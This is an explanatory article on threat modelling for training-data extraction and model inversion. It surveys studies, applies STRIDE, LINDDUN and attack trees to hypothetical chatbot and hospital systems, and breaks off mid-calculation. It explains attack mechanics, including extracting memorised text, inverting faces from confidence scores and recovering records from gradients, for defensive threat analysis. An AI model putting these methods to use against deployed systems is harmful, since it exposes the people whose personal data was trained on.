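# Threat modelling methods for training-data extraction and model inversion attacks

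## What are training-data extraction and model inversion, and what is threat modelling?

Training-data extraction and model inversion are privacy attacks that exploit the traces a machine-learning model retains of its training data. Extraction makes a model output examples from its training set, word for word or nearly so. Inversion reconstructs private features, or typical training inputs, from a model's outputs, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its gradients (which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result). Threat modelling, which comes from security engineering, is a structured exercise in which people describe a system, ask what can go wrong with it, decide what to do and check the result. For a trained model, the exercise should identify the ways someone could reach the training data.

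Meta trained its Llama 1 language models on text that included *The Great Gatsby*. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave these models the first part of a quotation from the novel and calculated how likely each one was to continue with the exact words in the book. The probability was about 35 per cent for the version with 30 billion parameters, so anyone who sent that opening repeatedly would expect to get the rest of the passage verbatim within about three tries. The novel is public, but models can also reproduce personal details in this way. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) obtained one person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

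*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an inversion attack on a face classifier. The attacker knows a person's name and can use a facial recognition system that returns a confidence score with each answer. The attack starts from an arbitrary image, then repeatedly works out which pixel changes would raise the score for that name and makes them. The attacker gets a synthetic, imperfect likeness of the person rather than a training photograph. For the most exposed of the three models tested, paid volunteers used the likeness to pick the right person out of a line-up more than 80 per cent of the time.

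### What the attacker gains

Two other attacks belong to the same family. The simplest way to distinguish the four is by what the attacker has before and after the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | A way to query a generative model | Actual training examples, exact or nearly exact |
| Model inversion | A model's outputs, gradients or weights | Private features, or a typical training input |
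| Membership inference | A complete record | A yes or no: was this record in the training set? |
| Attribute inference | Part of a person's record | The missing, usually sensitive, value |

Membership inference can do harm, although it looks like the mildest of these attacks because the attacker already has the record. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, give the example of a hospital that trains a classifier on the records of people with a certain illness, where confirming that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), treat membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction of the data as a search problem. An attacker who could reconstruct the training data perfectly could also tell whether any given record was in it. To reconstruct the data through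 membership inference, the attacker would need a set of candidate records that already contained the right ones.

Fredrikson and colleagues describe a well-known medical example of attribute inference. A model predicts the starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. The attacker knows everything about a patient except one marker. The algorithm runs the model with each possible value of that marker and compares the predicted dose with the patient's real one. It weights each value by how common it is and how close its prediction comes to the real dose, then returns the best. This works only when there are few possible values, so faces, with thousands of pixels, needed a new method.

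Both the genetic guess and the face were called "model inversion", and the term has been used inconsistently ever since. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, found that some papers treat attribute inference as a kind of inversion, others use the two names for the same attack, and one classes membership inference as inversion too. Later surveys also disagree. *SoK* (2025), on privacy-enhancing technologies, equates inversion with data reconstruction and places attribute inference under membership inference. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) reserves "inversion" for images typical of a class and lists reconstruction and extraction separately. From here on, *model inversion* means the reconstruction of private features or typical training inputs from outputs, gradients or weights. Under this definition, attribute inference is partial inversion, which is also how Oksuz, Halimi and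 Ayday (2026) classify it in *SoK*. Verbatim or near-verbatim output from a generative model counts as extraction.

Cavallaro and De Cristofaro object that an image typical of a class resembles the training inputs only when all members of the class look alike, as they do when the class is one person's face. Otherwise, a model inversion attack shows that the classifier learned what its classes look like, as intended. They also argue that if a model has learned a real correlation between visible traits and a disease, anyone can apply it to people who were never in the training data. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to every case. In tests on decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys, Fredrikson and colleagues inferred sensitive answers with no false positives for people known to be in the training set, and did significantly worse on people outside it. A correlation in the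 general population would not produce that gap.

### Memorisation

Extraction is possible because models memorise some of their training data. A model has memorised a training example if its weights encode that example, whether or not anyone has extracted it. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that the weights store statistical relationships, which for some texts are strong enough for the model to generate the text again. This differs from storing files in a database.

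A little arithmetic shows what "strong enough" means. A language model works through tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these:

Pr(continuation | opening) = Pr(token 1 | opening) × Pr(token 2 | opening, token 1) × …

The probability of generating a whole sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. If a model gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance, it would generate a run of fifty correctly about 0.5 per cent of the time. The probability is far lower for ordinary prose, because several next words are usually plausible. To reach 35 per cent over fifty tokens, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98 per cent on average. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a probability this high for training text almost always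 means the model has memorised it.

The arithmetic also shows that the copied text has to come from the model's weights, because a short opening does not contain the fifty tokens that follow it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) recounts a popular objection, on which the copying lies in the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI by arguing that a toothpick, measured in the right units and translated in the right way, also contains the day's lead article. The objection does apply to badly designed tests. Carlini and colleagues note that a model told to repeat a sentence will usually do so, which would make every sentence "memorised", so they prompted only with short openings.

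Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that data. Extraction is when a user intentionally gets the model to produce such a copy, and regurgitation is when the model outputs one, whatever the user intended. Memorisation happens during training, so a filter on the outputs can block the copy while the memorised text stays in the weights.

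For classifiers, which produce labels and no text, Wen and colleagues use a definition due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Train the model many times with a given example and many times without it, and record how often it labels that example correctly:

mem(example) = Pr(correct label, trained with it) − Pr(correct label, trained without it)

The score is near zero for an example that the model would get right even without training on it, and near one for an unusual example that it could only have memorized.

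Researchers long associated memorisation with overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on unseen data. GPT-2 barely overfitted, with a training loss (its average prediction error on the training text) only about 10 per cent below its loss on unseen text, but Carlini and colleagues still extracted training examples from it. A model can memorise a few documents verbatim with little effect on its average loss over millions, so a developer who checks only for overfitting will miss this memorisation.

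### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

What an attacker can do depends on what they can see. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker also sees its weights and internal values. A grey-box attacker falls in between, for instance knowing the model's architecture but not its weights, or having data that resembles the training set. Definitions vary slightly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes the training data in what a white-box attacker knows. This suits the study of worst cases in general but cannot be meant for extraction, because the attacker would already have the data they were trying to extract.

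In practice, "black-box" is used more loosely. The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' paper could obtain the probability of any sequence of words, which is much more than a chat window shows. The face attack needed confidence scores, and Fredrikson and colleagues say it would seem impossible if the model returned only a name. Oksuz and colleagues found the label applied even to services that return gradients to explain each decision. If the model is linear, with score w·x + b for an input x, the gradient of the score with respect to x is w, so a single query reveals the model's weights to an attacker who has no direct access to them.

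Wen and colleagues defend the two-way split by pointing out that tests at both extremes bound everything in between. But the bounds can be very far apart, and someone deciding whether a service should return confidence scores needs to know what happens at that exact setting.

### The four questions

Threat modelling usually follows four questions, which Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. The first, "What are we working on?", is meant to establish a shared picture of the system. For the second, "What can go wrong?", analysts use aids such as STRIDE and LINDDUN, which are checklists of security and privacy threats, or attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into steps. For the third, "What are we going to do about it?", an organisation can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The fourth,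 "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats, and now also covers whether anyone fixed them.

A hospital might train a diagnostic model on patient records and let outside clinics query it. An analyst would probably draw this system as a data flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores and outside parties, with arrows for the data moving between them. Here the stores are the patient database and the file of weights, the processes are the training run and the prediction service, and the outside parties are the clinics. An asset is anything that needs protection, in this case mainly the patient records. A trust boundary separates the parts of the system that the hospital controls from those it does not. Analysts look hardest at the arrows that cross this boundary, usually the incoming ones, although *Threat Modeling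 Data Analysis in Socio-technical Systems* (2017) adds that outgoing data may need inspection too.

For extraction and inversion, the outgoing arrow is the one that matters. The hospital's diagram has no line from the patient database to the clinics, and only predictions cross the boundary outwards, so a reader who did not know that models can memorise training data would see nothing wrong.

Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, studied twenty projects that Toreon, a Belgian security firm, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. Each project began with a kick-off meeting, followed by a session that typically produced a whiteboard sketch of a data flow diagram, a session to find threats, a ranking by an expert, and a review. The projects averaged about 69 hours. They judged the practice largely ad hoc and heavily reliant on the participants' experience,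 and noted that experts seldom consulted the published threat lists systematically.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

The phrase "threat model" has two senses, and Shostack (2025), in *Who Are “We”?*, traces how they diverged. In the older sense, a threat model can be as short as "a network attacker". In the newer sense, it is the product of the engineering exercise, with diagrams, lists of threats and measures against them. Papers on extraction and inversion use the older sense. Their "Threat model" section is an adversary specification, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues' attacker, for example, has black-box access and wants any memorised text, without targeting a particular victim.

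Researchers deliberately exclude some threats from an adversary specification. Fredrikson and colleagues explicitly exclude dishonest service providers, and clients who bypass authentication or exploit a bug in the server. They call these threats important but already well known, and the limit is sensible for a paper about what honest-looking queries can reveal. But if the hospital's engineers used the same specification as the threat model for their prediction service, they would analyse clinics that send clever queries and overlook an employee who copies the patient database. They would also miss an intruder who steals the file of weights, which turns a black-box attack into a white-box one. NIST's taxonomy has a similar gap because it leaves attacks on the hosting platform to conventional cybersecurity.

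An engineer can make the opposite mistake by faulting a paper for an incomplete threat model, because an experiment isn't meant to cover everything an audit would.

Threat modellers can start from the system, its assets or an attacker, and *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* (2021) notes that some methods combine these starting points. In a system-centred analysis, modellers examine each part and arrow of a diagram for what could go wrong. In an asset-centred analysis, they start from what needs protecting and work back to the ways of reaching it, as *ATLAS* (2026) does for the security of computer chips. In an attacker-centred analysis, they consider what an adversary with particular aims and means would try. This last approach can use adversary specifications from research papers almost unchanged, whereas in a system-centred analysis modellers must first work out where those specifications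 fit on the diagram.

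## How do STRIDE and LINDDUN find these attacks from a system diagram?

Analysts apply STRIDE's security categories and LINDDUN's privacy categories in much the same way. They draw a data flow diagram of the system and check each part against the categories. When a category applies, they trace it to a specific cause and record the result as a threat. A choice at any of these steps can decide whether they record extraction or inversion.

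In this example, a company wants a chatbot to answer employees' questions about leave, pay and benefits. It buys a language model from a supplier and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on the company's own personnel records. A cloud firm runs part of the fine-tuning on its computers. Employees type questions into an internal web page and read the answers.

### Drawing the chatbot

The outside parties in the diagram are the employees, the supplier and the cloud firm. The processes are the fine-tuning job and the chat service. The data stores are the personnel database, the chat log and the model registry, which holds the weights.

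| Flow | What it carries | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel database to fine-tuning job | Personnel records | The records, if someone copies or intercepts them |
| Supplier to fine-tuning job | Weights of the original model | Personnel records later on, if the supplier planted a backdoor that makes them easier to reconstruct |
| Fine-tuning job to cloud firm and back | Gradients and other intermediate values | Personnel records, through inversion |
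| Fine-tuning job to model registry, then to chat service | Fine-tuned weights | Memorised records, if someone steals the file |
| Employee to chat service | Questions | Personal details that employees volunteer |
| Chat service to employee | Answers | Memorised records (extraction), a missing detail about a colleague (partial inversion), or the fact that a record was in the training set (membership inference) |
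| Chat service to chat log | Copies of questions and answers | Any record that an answer reproduced |

Only the first flow openly carries personnel records. Extraction and inversion work through the answers, weights and gradients.

Studies differ on how to draw the model itself, and the choice affects which threats STRIDE finds. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi applied STRIDE to a healthcare system that makes predictions about patients from their medical data. They drew the model registry as a data store because, like a database, it responds to queries. Some earlier studies had drawn the model as an outside party. STRIDE applies a different set of threat categories to each kind of element, and the set for outside parties doesn't include information disclosure. A company that rents a ready-made chatbot over the internet would naturally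 draw it as an outside party, and then only the arrow carrying the chatbot's answers would prompt a check for leaks.

### Checking the diagram against STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE, named after the initials of its six threat categories: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (changing data or code without permission), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Analysts check outside parties for spoofing and repudiation. They check data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, data stores for the same three plus repudiation, and processes for all six.

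On the flow of answers to employees, tampering would mean that someone alters an answer in transit, and denial of service would mean that someone blocks it. Information disclosure could mean that an eavesdropper intercepts the answer, or that the answer contains a colleague's salary because the model memorised it. Extraction, inversion and membership inference all involve disclosures from the model itself, which the category's name doesn't indicate. An analyst who thinks only of eavesdroppers will recommend encryption, which doesn't keep the salary out of the answer the employee receives.

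Jaal and Bahsi found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of the healthcare system, eight specific to machine learning and ten conventional. They placed membership inference on the flow that carries predictions back to the central system. Inversion could use the same flow, but neither inversion nor extraction appears in the selection of threats they tabulate. The confidentiality threats in that selection involve network sniffing, malware and software flaws. STRIDE's attack trees break its categories down into causes, but they deal with ordinary software, so Jaal and Bahsi took the machine-learning attacks from separate published taxonomies.

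Trust boundaries can also lead analysts to miss threats. Jaal and Bahsi skipped flows that stay inside a boundary because they assumed the organisation's own procedures protect them, so they did not examine the trained model as it passes from training to tuning. In the chatbot's diagram, an analyst might draw one boundary around the company and its cloud firm, perhaps because a contract binds them, and would then not check the gradients that pass between them.

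Four experts reviewed the healthcare analysis and agreed that its threats were relevant, but two of them mentioned rogue employees or insiders. Everyone who uses the personnel chatbot is an insider. STRIDE is more helpful with the steps that prepare for an attack. To send enough queries, an employee might have to get round a usage limit, which fits well under elevation of privilege, or borrow a colleague's account, which fits well under spoofing.

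### Treating the model as an asset

STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of STRIDE to machine learning, starts from the assets that a project produces, such as training data, models and their outputs. For each asset, analysts work out how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate and which STRIDE category corresponds to that property. STRIDE-AI redefines these properties for machine learning. For example, a training set is confidential if observing the trained model reveals no more about any entry than observing a model trained with a random entry in its place. This definition covers extraction, inversion and membership inference, even if no one has intercepted a message or broken into a database. It also links the data's confidentiality to the model, a connection that a diagram of data stores and flows does not show by itself.

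Analysts have to do this mapping by hand, as von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues point out in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024). Their tool, ThreatFinderAI, automates the lookup. Users name a key asset and a security goal, then draw the system with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets. The software identifies the assets in the drawing and retrieves matching threats from three public catalogues: one by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Exchange of the security foundation OWASP, and ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems by the research organisation MITRE. Users choose the relevant threats, look up countermeasures and can then estimate financial losses. They should include data collection in the drawing even when a supplier has already trained the model, so for the chatbot they would also draw the supplier's training data.

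To test the tool, four experts modelled a clinical data platform by hand and found 44 threats, all of which were among the 96 in the tool's catalogue. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then used the tool on the same platform. According to the experts, four of them, including a pharmacist, identified every relevant threat. This is encouraging for a tool meant to help beginners, but the trial could not reveal threats missed by both the experts and the catalogue, because the experts' list served as the answer key. Users also had to discard many less relevant suggestions themselves.

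In a second trial, a law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from its customer data. ThreatFinderAI suggested six threats to the confidentiality of that data. The analyst removed the three that arise during development, which was reasonable because the firm would not train the model on customer data. The remaining threats were leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the customer database. Removing development threats would be a mistake for the personnel chatbot, because its records enter the system during development.

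### Checking the diagram against LINDDUN

LINDDUN was modelled on STRIDE, but its categories describe harms to the people whose data a system handles. *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation* (Sion, Wuyts and colleagues) defines all seven. Some names have changed slightly since, and the table uses the current ones.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Someone connects two pieces of data about a person, even without knowing who it is | Two answers about the same unnamed colleague reveal more together than apart |
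| Identifying | Someone picks a person out of a group | An answer mentions a job title that only one employee holds |
| Non-repudiation | A person cannot deny having done something | The chat log proves that an employee asked about sick leave |
| Detecting | Someone learns that data about a person exists, without reading it | Membership inference |
| Data disclosure | Someone learns the content of the data | Extraction and inversion |
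| Unawareness and unintervenability | People do not know what happens to their data, or cannot influence it | Employees do not know that the company trained a model on their records |
| Non-compliance | The processing breaks a law, regulation or policy | The company had no legal basis for using the records in this way |

Membership inference closely matches LINDDUN's definition of detecting, because the attacker learns that a record was present without reading it. A single successful extraction can fall into several categories. If the chatbot reproduces a colleague's name and salary, it discloses data, identifies a person and gives other employees information they can link to other data. Analysts therefore have several chances to notice the problem, but they may also record it more than once.

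LINDDUN's categories can conflict with those of STRIDE. STRIDE classes the ability to deny an action as a threat, while LINDDUN classes the inability to deny it as one. A detailed chat log therefore protects the company but puts its employees' privacy at risk.

Originally, LINDDUN analysts examined each element of the diagram separately. They checked processes, stores and flows for every category except unawareness, and outside parties only for linking, identifying and unawareness. Sion and colleagues argue that this leads analysts to miss some threats, record others that cannot occur and write the same one down twice. For example, an analyst may notice that the results from a social network's database identify people, but overlook that the queries also identify whoever sends them. Similarly, an analyst of the chat service might note that employees' questions could reach the wrong people,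 consider disclosure covered and fail to check the training data.

Sion and colleagues instead examine each interaction, which has a source, a flow and a destination. A threat belongs to the source if it arises because the source shares the data, to the flow if it arises in transit, and to the destination if it arises from how the recipient stores or processes the data. When the chat service answers an employee, extraction belongs to the source, eavesdropping to the flow, and a copy left on the employee's laptop to the destination. Analysts who must fill in all three are less likely to stop at eavesdropping. The revised template differs from the original in 17 of its 105 cells, with five threats added and twelve removed. These changes came from expert judgement and worked examples, and a count of threats found in real systems would be stronger evidence.

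Once a category applies, analysts turn to its threat tree, which divides the category into increasingly specific characteristics that describe how or why the threat arises. They then record the threat, where it occurs in the diagram, and its cause. For the chatbot, a useful entry would be that the chat service may send an employee a colleague's salary because the model memorised it during fine-tuning. Analysts can write this only if the tree lists memorisation as a cause or they already know about it.

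### A version of LINDDUN for generative AI

Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) set out to supply causes of this kind in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*. They considered existing resources either too general or unconnected to any particular system design. PLOT4AI, for example, is a deck of 138 cards on threats from AI, ranging from data governance to environmental impact, but it has no procedure for deriving specific threats from a diagram.

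They surveyed roughly sixty papers (the introduction gives 58, the methods section 65), mostly from leading security and machine-learning conferences, and sorted the attacks into six common attacker models. They also did a case study of a chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and their own employment data. Three researchers applied the existing LINDDUN to its diagram, interaction by interaction, and found 127 threats, which two industry practitioners reviewed. This chatbot looks up documents and records when a question arrives, a technique called retrieval. Its personal data therefore sits in a store that engineers can inspect and correct, whereas the personnel chatbot holds some of the same kind of data in its weights, where engineers can't inspect or correct it.

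The result is 100 new examples and nine new characteristics in three of the seven categories. Two of the characteristics concern data disclosure, five concern unawareness and unintervenability, and two concern compliance with AI law and standards. Many of them deal with problems other than extraction, such as false statements that a model generates about a person, or chatbots that manipulate their users. One applies to memorised records, which is that people cannot easily have their personal data erased once a model has been trained on it.

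The important addition for inversion is DD.1.3, "Data Type Structure", in the data disclosure tree. It covers intermediate data that looks meaningless but that someone can turn back into the original personal data. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains that one branch covers how a system encodes data and another, DD.1.3.2, covers values that a model derives from it. These include gradients, activations (the outputs of a model's internal layers) and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model).

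A small calculation shows why such values can be reversible. Suppose that the first layer of a simple network computes z = Wx + b from a single record x, where W and b are the parameters that training adjusts. Write g for the gradient of the training error with respect to z. The gradients for the parameters are then:

gradient for b = g

gradient for W = g xᵀ

Each row of the second gradient is the record x multiplied by one entry of g. Anyone who sees both gradients can take a row where that entry is not zero, divide it by that entry and recover the record exactly. Recovery is harder in practice because training usually averages the gradients of several records and the attacker may see only some of the values, but there is no general reason to treat gradients as anonymous.

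In the chatbot's diagram, DD.1.3 applies to the exchange between the fine-tuning job and the cloud firm. It would also apply if several subsidiaries used federated learning, training a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of records. Without DD.1.3, an analyst could easily decide that such an exchange contains no personal data and overlook the threat.

Liao and colleagues then tried the framework on a more complex system, a phone or laptop assistant whose AI agents book travel, order food and write messages for the user. Three analysts found 98 threats without needing to add another characteristic to the trees. Nine of those threats rested on new characteristics, and Liao and colleagues take this low share as support for extending LINDDUN rather than replacing it, which seems fair. The test is weaker evidence that the trees are complete, because the analysts searched with the framework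 they were testing, nobody analysed the same assistant without it, and the exercise left out interactions that the chatbot study had already covered.

The framework is also limited because Liao and colleagues excluded security papers that do not mainly address privacy, including those on stealing models. But a stolen weights file would give an attacker white-box access to everything the personnel chatbot has memorised. A team using LINDDUN for the chatbot would still need STRIDE, or something like it, for the model registry.

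### Using language models to find the threats

Checking every interaction by hand is slow, and several tools now use language models to do it. *PILLAR* (Mollaeefar, Bissoli and Ranise, 2024) automates LINDDUN this way. It can generate a data flow diagram from a written description and check each interaction, or draw threat cards from a deck and have several simulated experts debate whether each applies. It uses LINDDUN's own categories and has no separate catalogue of attacks on models.

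*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) added such a store. Its system has two knowledge bases, one for the LINDDUN trees and one for attacks on AI systems, including membership inference, model inversion and training-data extraction, taken from about 30 publications. The software describes each flow in the diagram by its source, destination, type of data, sensitivity and stage in the model's life. It retrieves the seven most relevant passages from the knowledge bases and gives them to a language model, which returns a list of threats with a justification and a LINDDUN category for each. For the chatbot, the flow of answers to employees should bring up the passage on extraction if someone has described the flow well enough for the search to match it.

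The PriMod4AI evaluation covered a face authentication system and a self-driving car, using two language models, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. Because there was no expert list of correct threats, the reference for the LINDDUN categories was PILLAR's output, after a human analyst had removed irrelevant threats. Across the two systems and models, PriMod4AI found between 78 and 85 per cent of the combinations of data flow and category that PILLAR had found. These figures measure agreement between two automated tools, and PILLAR may have been wrong.

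For the full list, including attacks on models, they measured how far the two language models agreed. The models agreed on 72 to 78 per cent of threats, counting those that both left out. Savaliya and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa values of 0.69 and 0.75 are hard to reconcile with the raw figures. If two models give yes-or-no answers on a single list and agree 78 per cent of the time, chance agreement is at least about 48 per cent, so kappa is at most about 0.58. At 72 per cent agreement, the limit is about 0.48. The raw agreement is safer to use.

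Even the raw figure may overstate how much the models agreed. To match threats that the models had worded differently, the software merged two names if the words they shared made up more than 20 per cent of all the distinct words in both. "Model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" would therefore count as the same threat because they share two of four words, although the first recovers data and the second copies the model. Both language models also drew on the same knowledge bases, so they could agree because they used the same passage. Even so, one model found nine kinds of attack on the face authentication system and the other found five. A company that ran only one of the models on its chatbot could not tell how many attacks that model had missed.

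### Does the original LINDDUN cover inversion and membership inference?

Savaliya and colleagues state that LINDDUN does not cover membership inference or model inversion, which is why they built their second knowledge base. Liao and colleagues found that LINDDUN's existing categories still capture many of the privacy risks of generative AI. They classify the detection of a record under "detecting" and the recovery of training data under "data disclosure". They consider a substantial extension necessary only where intermediate values are exposed.

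PriMod4AI's output supports Liao and colleagues on the categories. A sample result for the face authentication system lists a model inversion attack on stored embeddings under "Disclosure of information". Savaliya and colleagues also mapped every attack in their knowledge base to the closest LINDDUN category. If inversion lay outside LINDDUN, no category would be suitable.

Savaliya and colleagues make the better case about the causes. A category called data disclosure is broad enough to include almost any leak, but it does not help an analyst who has never heard of inversion. Liao and colleagues partly concede this, citing PriMod4AI to support their statement that LINDDUN does not fully account for model-specific risks. The original LINDDUN's categories can therefore include these attacks, but its threat trees lacked some of the knowledge analysts need to find them.

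How much this matters in practice is still unclear. The chatbot study used the original LINDDUN, but its analysts were threat modelling researchers on a project that was also surveying the attack literature. A better test would give the personnel chatbot's diagram to ordinary software engineers, some with the original trees and some with the new ones, and count how many in each group list extraction.

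### Choosing a mitigation

Finding the cause of a threat is useful only if it helps someone choose a remedy. In their position paper, Bellemans and colleagues argue that the link from cause to remedy is missing for generative AI. Most guidance matches remedies to whole categories of threat, so it doesn't use the detail that analysts gained by working down the tree. For data disclosure in the personnel chatbot, an engineer might restrict access to the personnel database, which would not stop the model from revealing salaries it has already memorised.

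Existing remedies also rest on assumptions that may not hold. Many let people see, correct or delete their stored records, but deleting an employee's record from the database does not remove it from the model's weights. According to a count cited by Bellemans and colleagues, 59 designs in one widely used privacy catalogue concern processes, such as informing people, and only 19 concern the data itself. Leaks of training data mostly need remedies that deal with the data itself.

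They recommend linking remedies to specific causes, stating the conditions under which each works, and ruling out impossible ones before ranking the rest. They leave building such a guide to future research. The most important condition is often who controls the training data, the weights and the prompts. DP-SGD, for instance, provides differential privacy by adding noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. A company that uses a supplier's finished model over the internet cannot apply it, because the supplier does the training.

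The company with the personnel chatbot has more options because it does its own fine-tuning. It can leave salaries and medical details out of the training data, fine-tune with DP-SGD, or keep the records in a database and have the chatbot retrieve only the asking employee's own. None of these affects what the model memorised before the company bought it.

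## How does an attack tree lay out the routes to training data?

STRIDE and LINDDUN identify separate threats, each tied to one place in a diagram, but an attacker often needs several things at once. To get a colleague's salary out of the personnel chatbot, an employee might have to know how the record begins and get round a usage limit. The attempt would still fail if the model had not memorised the record. An attack tree shows how such steps combine. Its root is the attacker's goal, which analysts divide into smaller steps until they see no reason to go further. The last steps are the leaves.

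Schneier (1999) introduced the term in *Attack Trees* with the example of opening a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly and come back later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the burglar must be listening and the owner must say the combination aloud.

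Analysts then give each leaf a value and work upwards. Schneier first used the values "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. With the values in his example, the only possible attacks on the safe were cutting it open and bribing the owner.

### From a tree to a set of routes

Schneier explained all this informally, and according to Mantel and Probst (2019) the resulting ambiguity led other researchers to criticise attack trees. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, supplied an exact meaning. In their account a tree stands for a set of attacks, which they call an attack suite. Each attack is a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal, so it is a route in the sense used here. Three rules produce the set:

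- A leaf has one route, which consists of that leaf alone.
- An OR node has all the routes of all its children.
- An AND node has every route that someone can make by taking one route from each child and joining them.

For example, a burglar who wants to enter a building must open the door, and must also steal the key, force the lock or pick it. This tree has three routes, each of which includes opening the door. The number of routes can grow quickly. An AND node over ten choices with two options each has 1,024 routes.

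Mauw and Oostdijk treat two trees as equivalent if they have the same routes, even if the nodes in between are arranged differently. They regard the arrangement as a by-product of how the analysts worked. This matters for the arithmetic below because some common calculations give different answers for equivalent trees.

Simple attack trees also don't specify the order of steps in a route. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) covers trees with a sequential AND node, whose children must succeed from left to right. Order can matter for a trained model because someone who copies a hospital's model before the hospital fine-tunes it on patient notes can't extract those notes from the copy. In a simple tree, analysts can account for this by wording the leaf as "copy the fine-tuned weights".

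### A tree for a hospital's model

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its patient notes and lets outside clinics query it. Someone at one of the clinics wants a particular patient's record. The attack tree for this example is written as an outline, the form Schneier used for larger trees, and all its probabilities are invented.

- Obtain the named patient's record (OR)
  - Route A: extract it by querying the model (AND)
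    - Know how the record begins: 0.5
    - Send enough queries: 0.9
    - The model has memorised the record: 0.3
  - Route B: recover it from the weights (AND)
    - Obtain the fine-tuned weights: 0.4
    - The model has memorised the record: 0.3
  - Route C: steal the stored patient notes: 0.01

The memorisation leaf represents whether the model memorised the record during training. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define a leaf as an indivisible action of the attacker, but no attacker in this tree does anything to cause the memorisation. The leaf still belongs in the tree because routes A and B both fail without it. Its probability reflects the analysts' uncertainty about this patient's record, and an attacker who fails once cannot improve it by trying again.

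Route C is ordinary theft and doesn't involve the model. Schneier found that people overlooked similarly simple attacks on PGP, a program for encrypting email. They argued about how long its keys should be, although an attacker could record what the victim typed much more easily than break the encryption.

Schneier recommends thinking of every attack on the goal, repeating this for each step, and then giving the tree to someone else to add to, possibly over several months. He warns that the analysts may still have forgotten an attack. A second analyst would probably add to the hospital's tree, for instance by noting that an intruder might intercept another clinic's answers or find a record in the log of past queries.

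### The rules for combining values

The rule at each node depends on what the analysts want to know.

| Question | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest route cost? | Minimum | Sum |
| What is the lowest level of skill that suffices? | Minimum | Maximum |
| How likely is the likeliest route to work? | Maximum | Product |
| How likely is it that at least one route works? | 1 − ∏(1 − p) | Product |

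Under Schneier's cost rules, an attacker can choose the cheapest option at an OR node but must pay for every step at an AND node. Suppose that learning how the record begins costs €2,000, the queries cost €500, the weights cost €20,000, stealing the notes costs €50,000 and memorisation costs the attacker nothing. Route A then costs €2,500, route B €20,000 and route C €50,000, so the cost at the root is €2,500.

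In the last row, p is the probability that a given child succeeds, and ∏ means the product of the terms for all the children. The formula is one minus the chance that every child fails. It is correct only if the children are independent, meaning that knowing whether one succeeded would not change the probabilities for the others. The product at an AND node needs the same assumption.

For the hospital, the products are:

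Route A = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135

Route B = 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Route C = 0.01

The likeliest route therefore works with a probability of 0.135. The formula for at least one route gives:

1 − (0.865 × 0.88 × 0.99) ≈ 0.25

An attacker who can try only one route would choose A and succeed 13.5 per cent of the time. The higher of the two results is wrong, and is for an attacker who tries every route.

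### The shared memorisation step

The figure of 0.25 is too high because routes A and B are not independent. If A fails because the model never memorised the record, B must fail as well, but the formula still uses B's usual chance of success. Analysts can correct this by considering separately the cases where the model did and did not memorise the record.

If the model has memorised the record, route A works with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, route B with 0.4 and route C with 0.01. At least one works with a probability of 1 − (0.55 × 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 0.673. If the model has not memorised it, only route C is left. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

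0.3 × 0.673 + 0.7 × 0.01 ≈ 0.21

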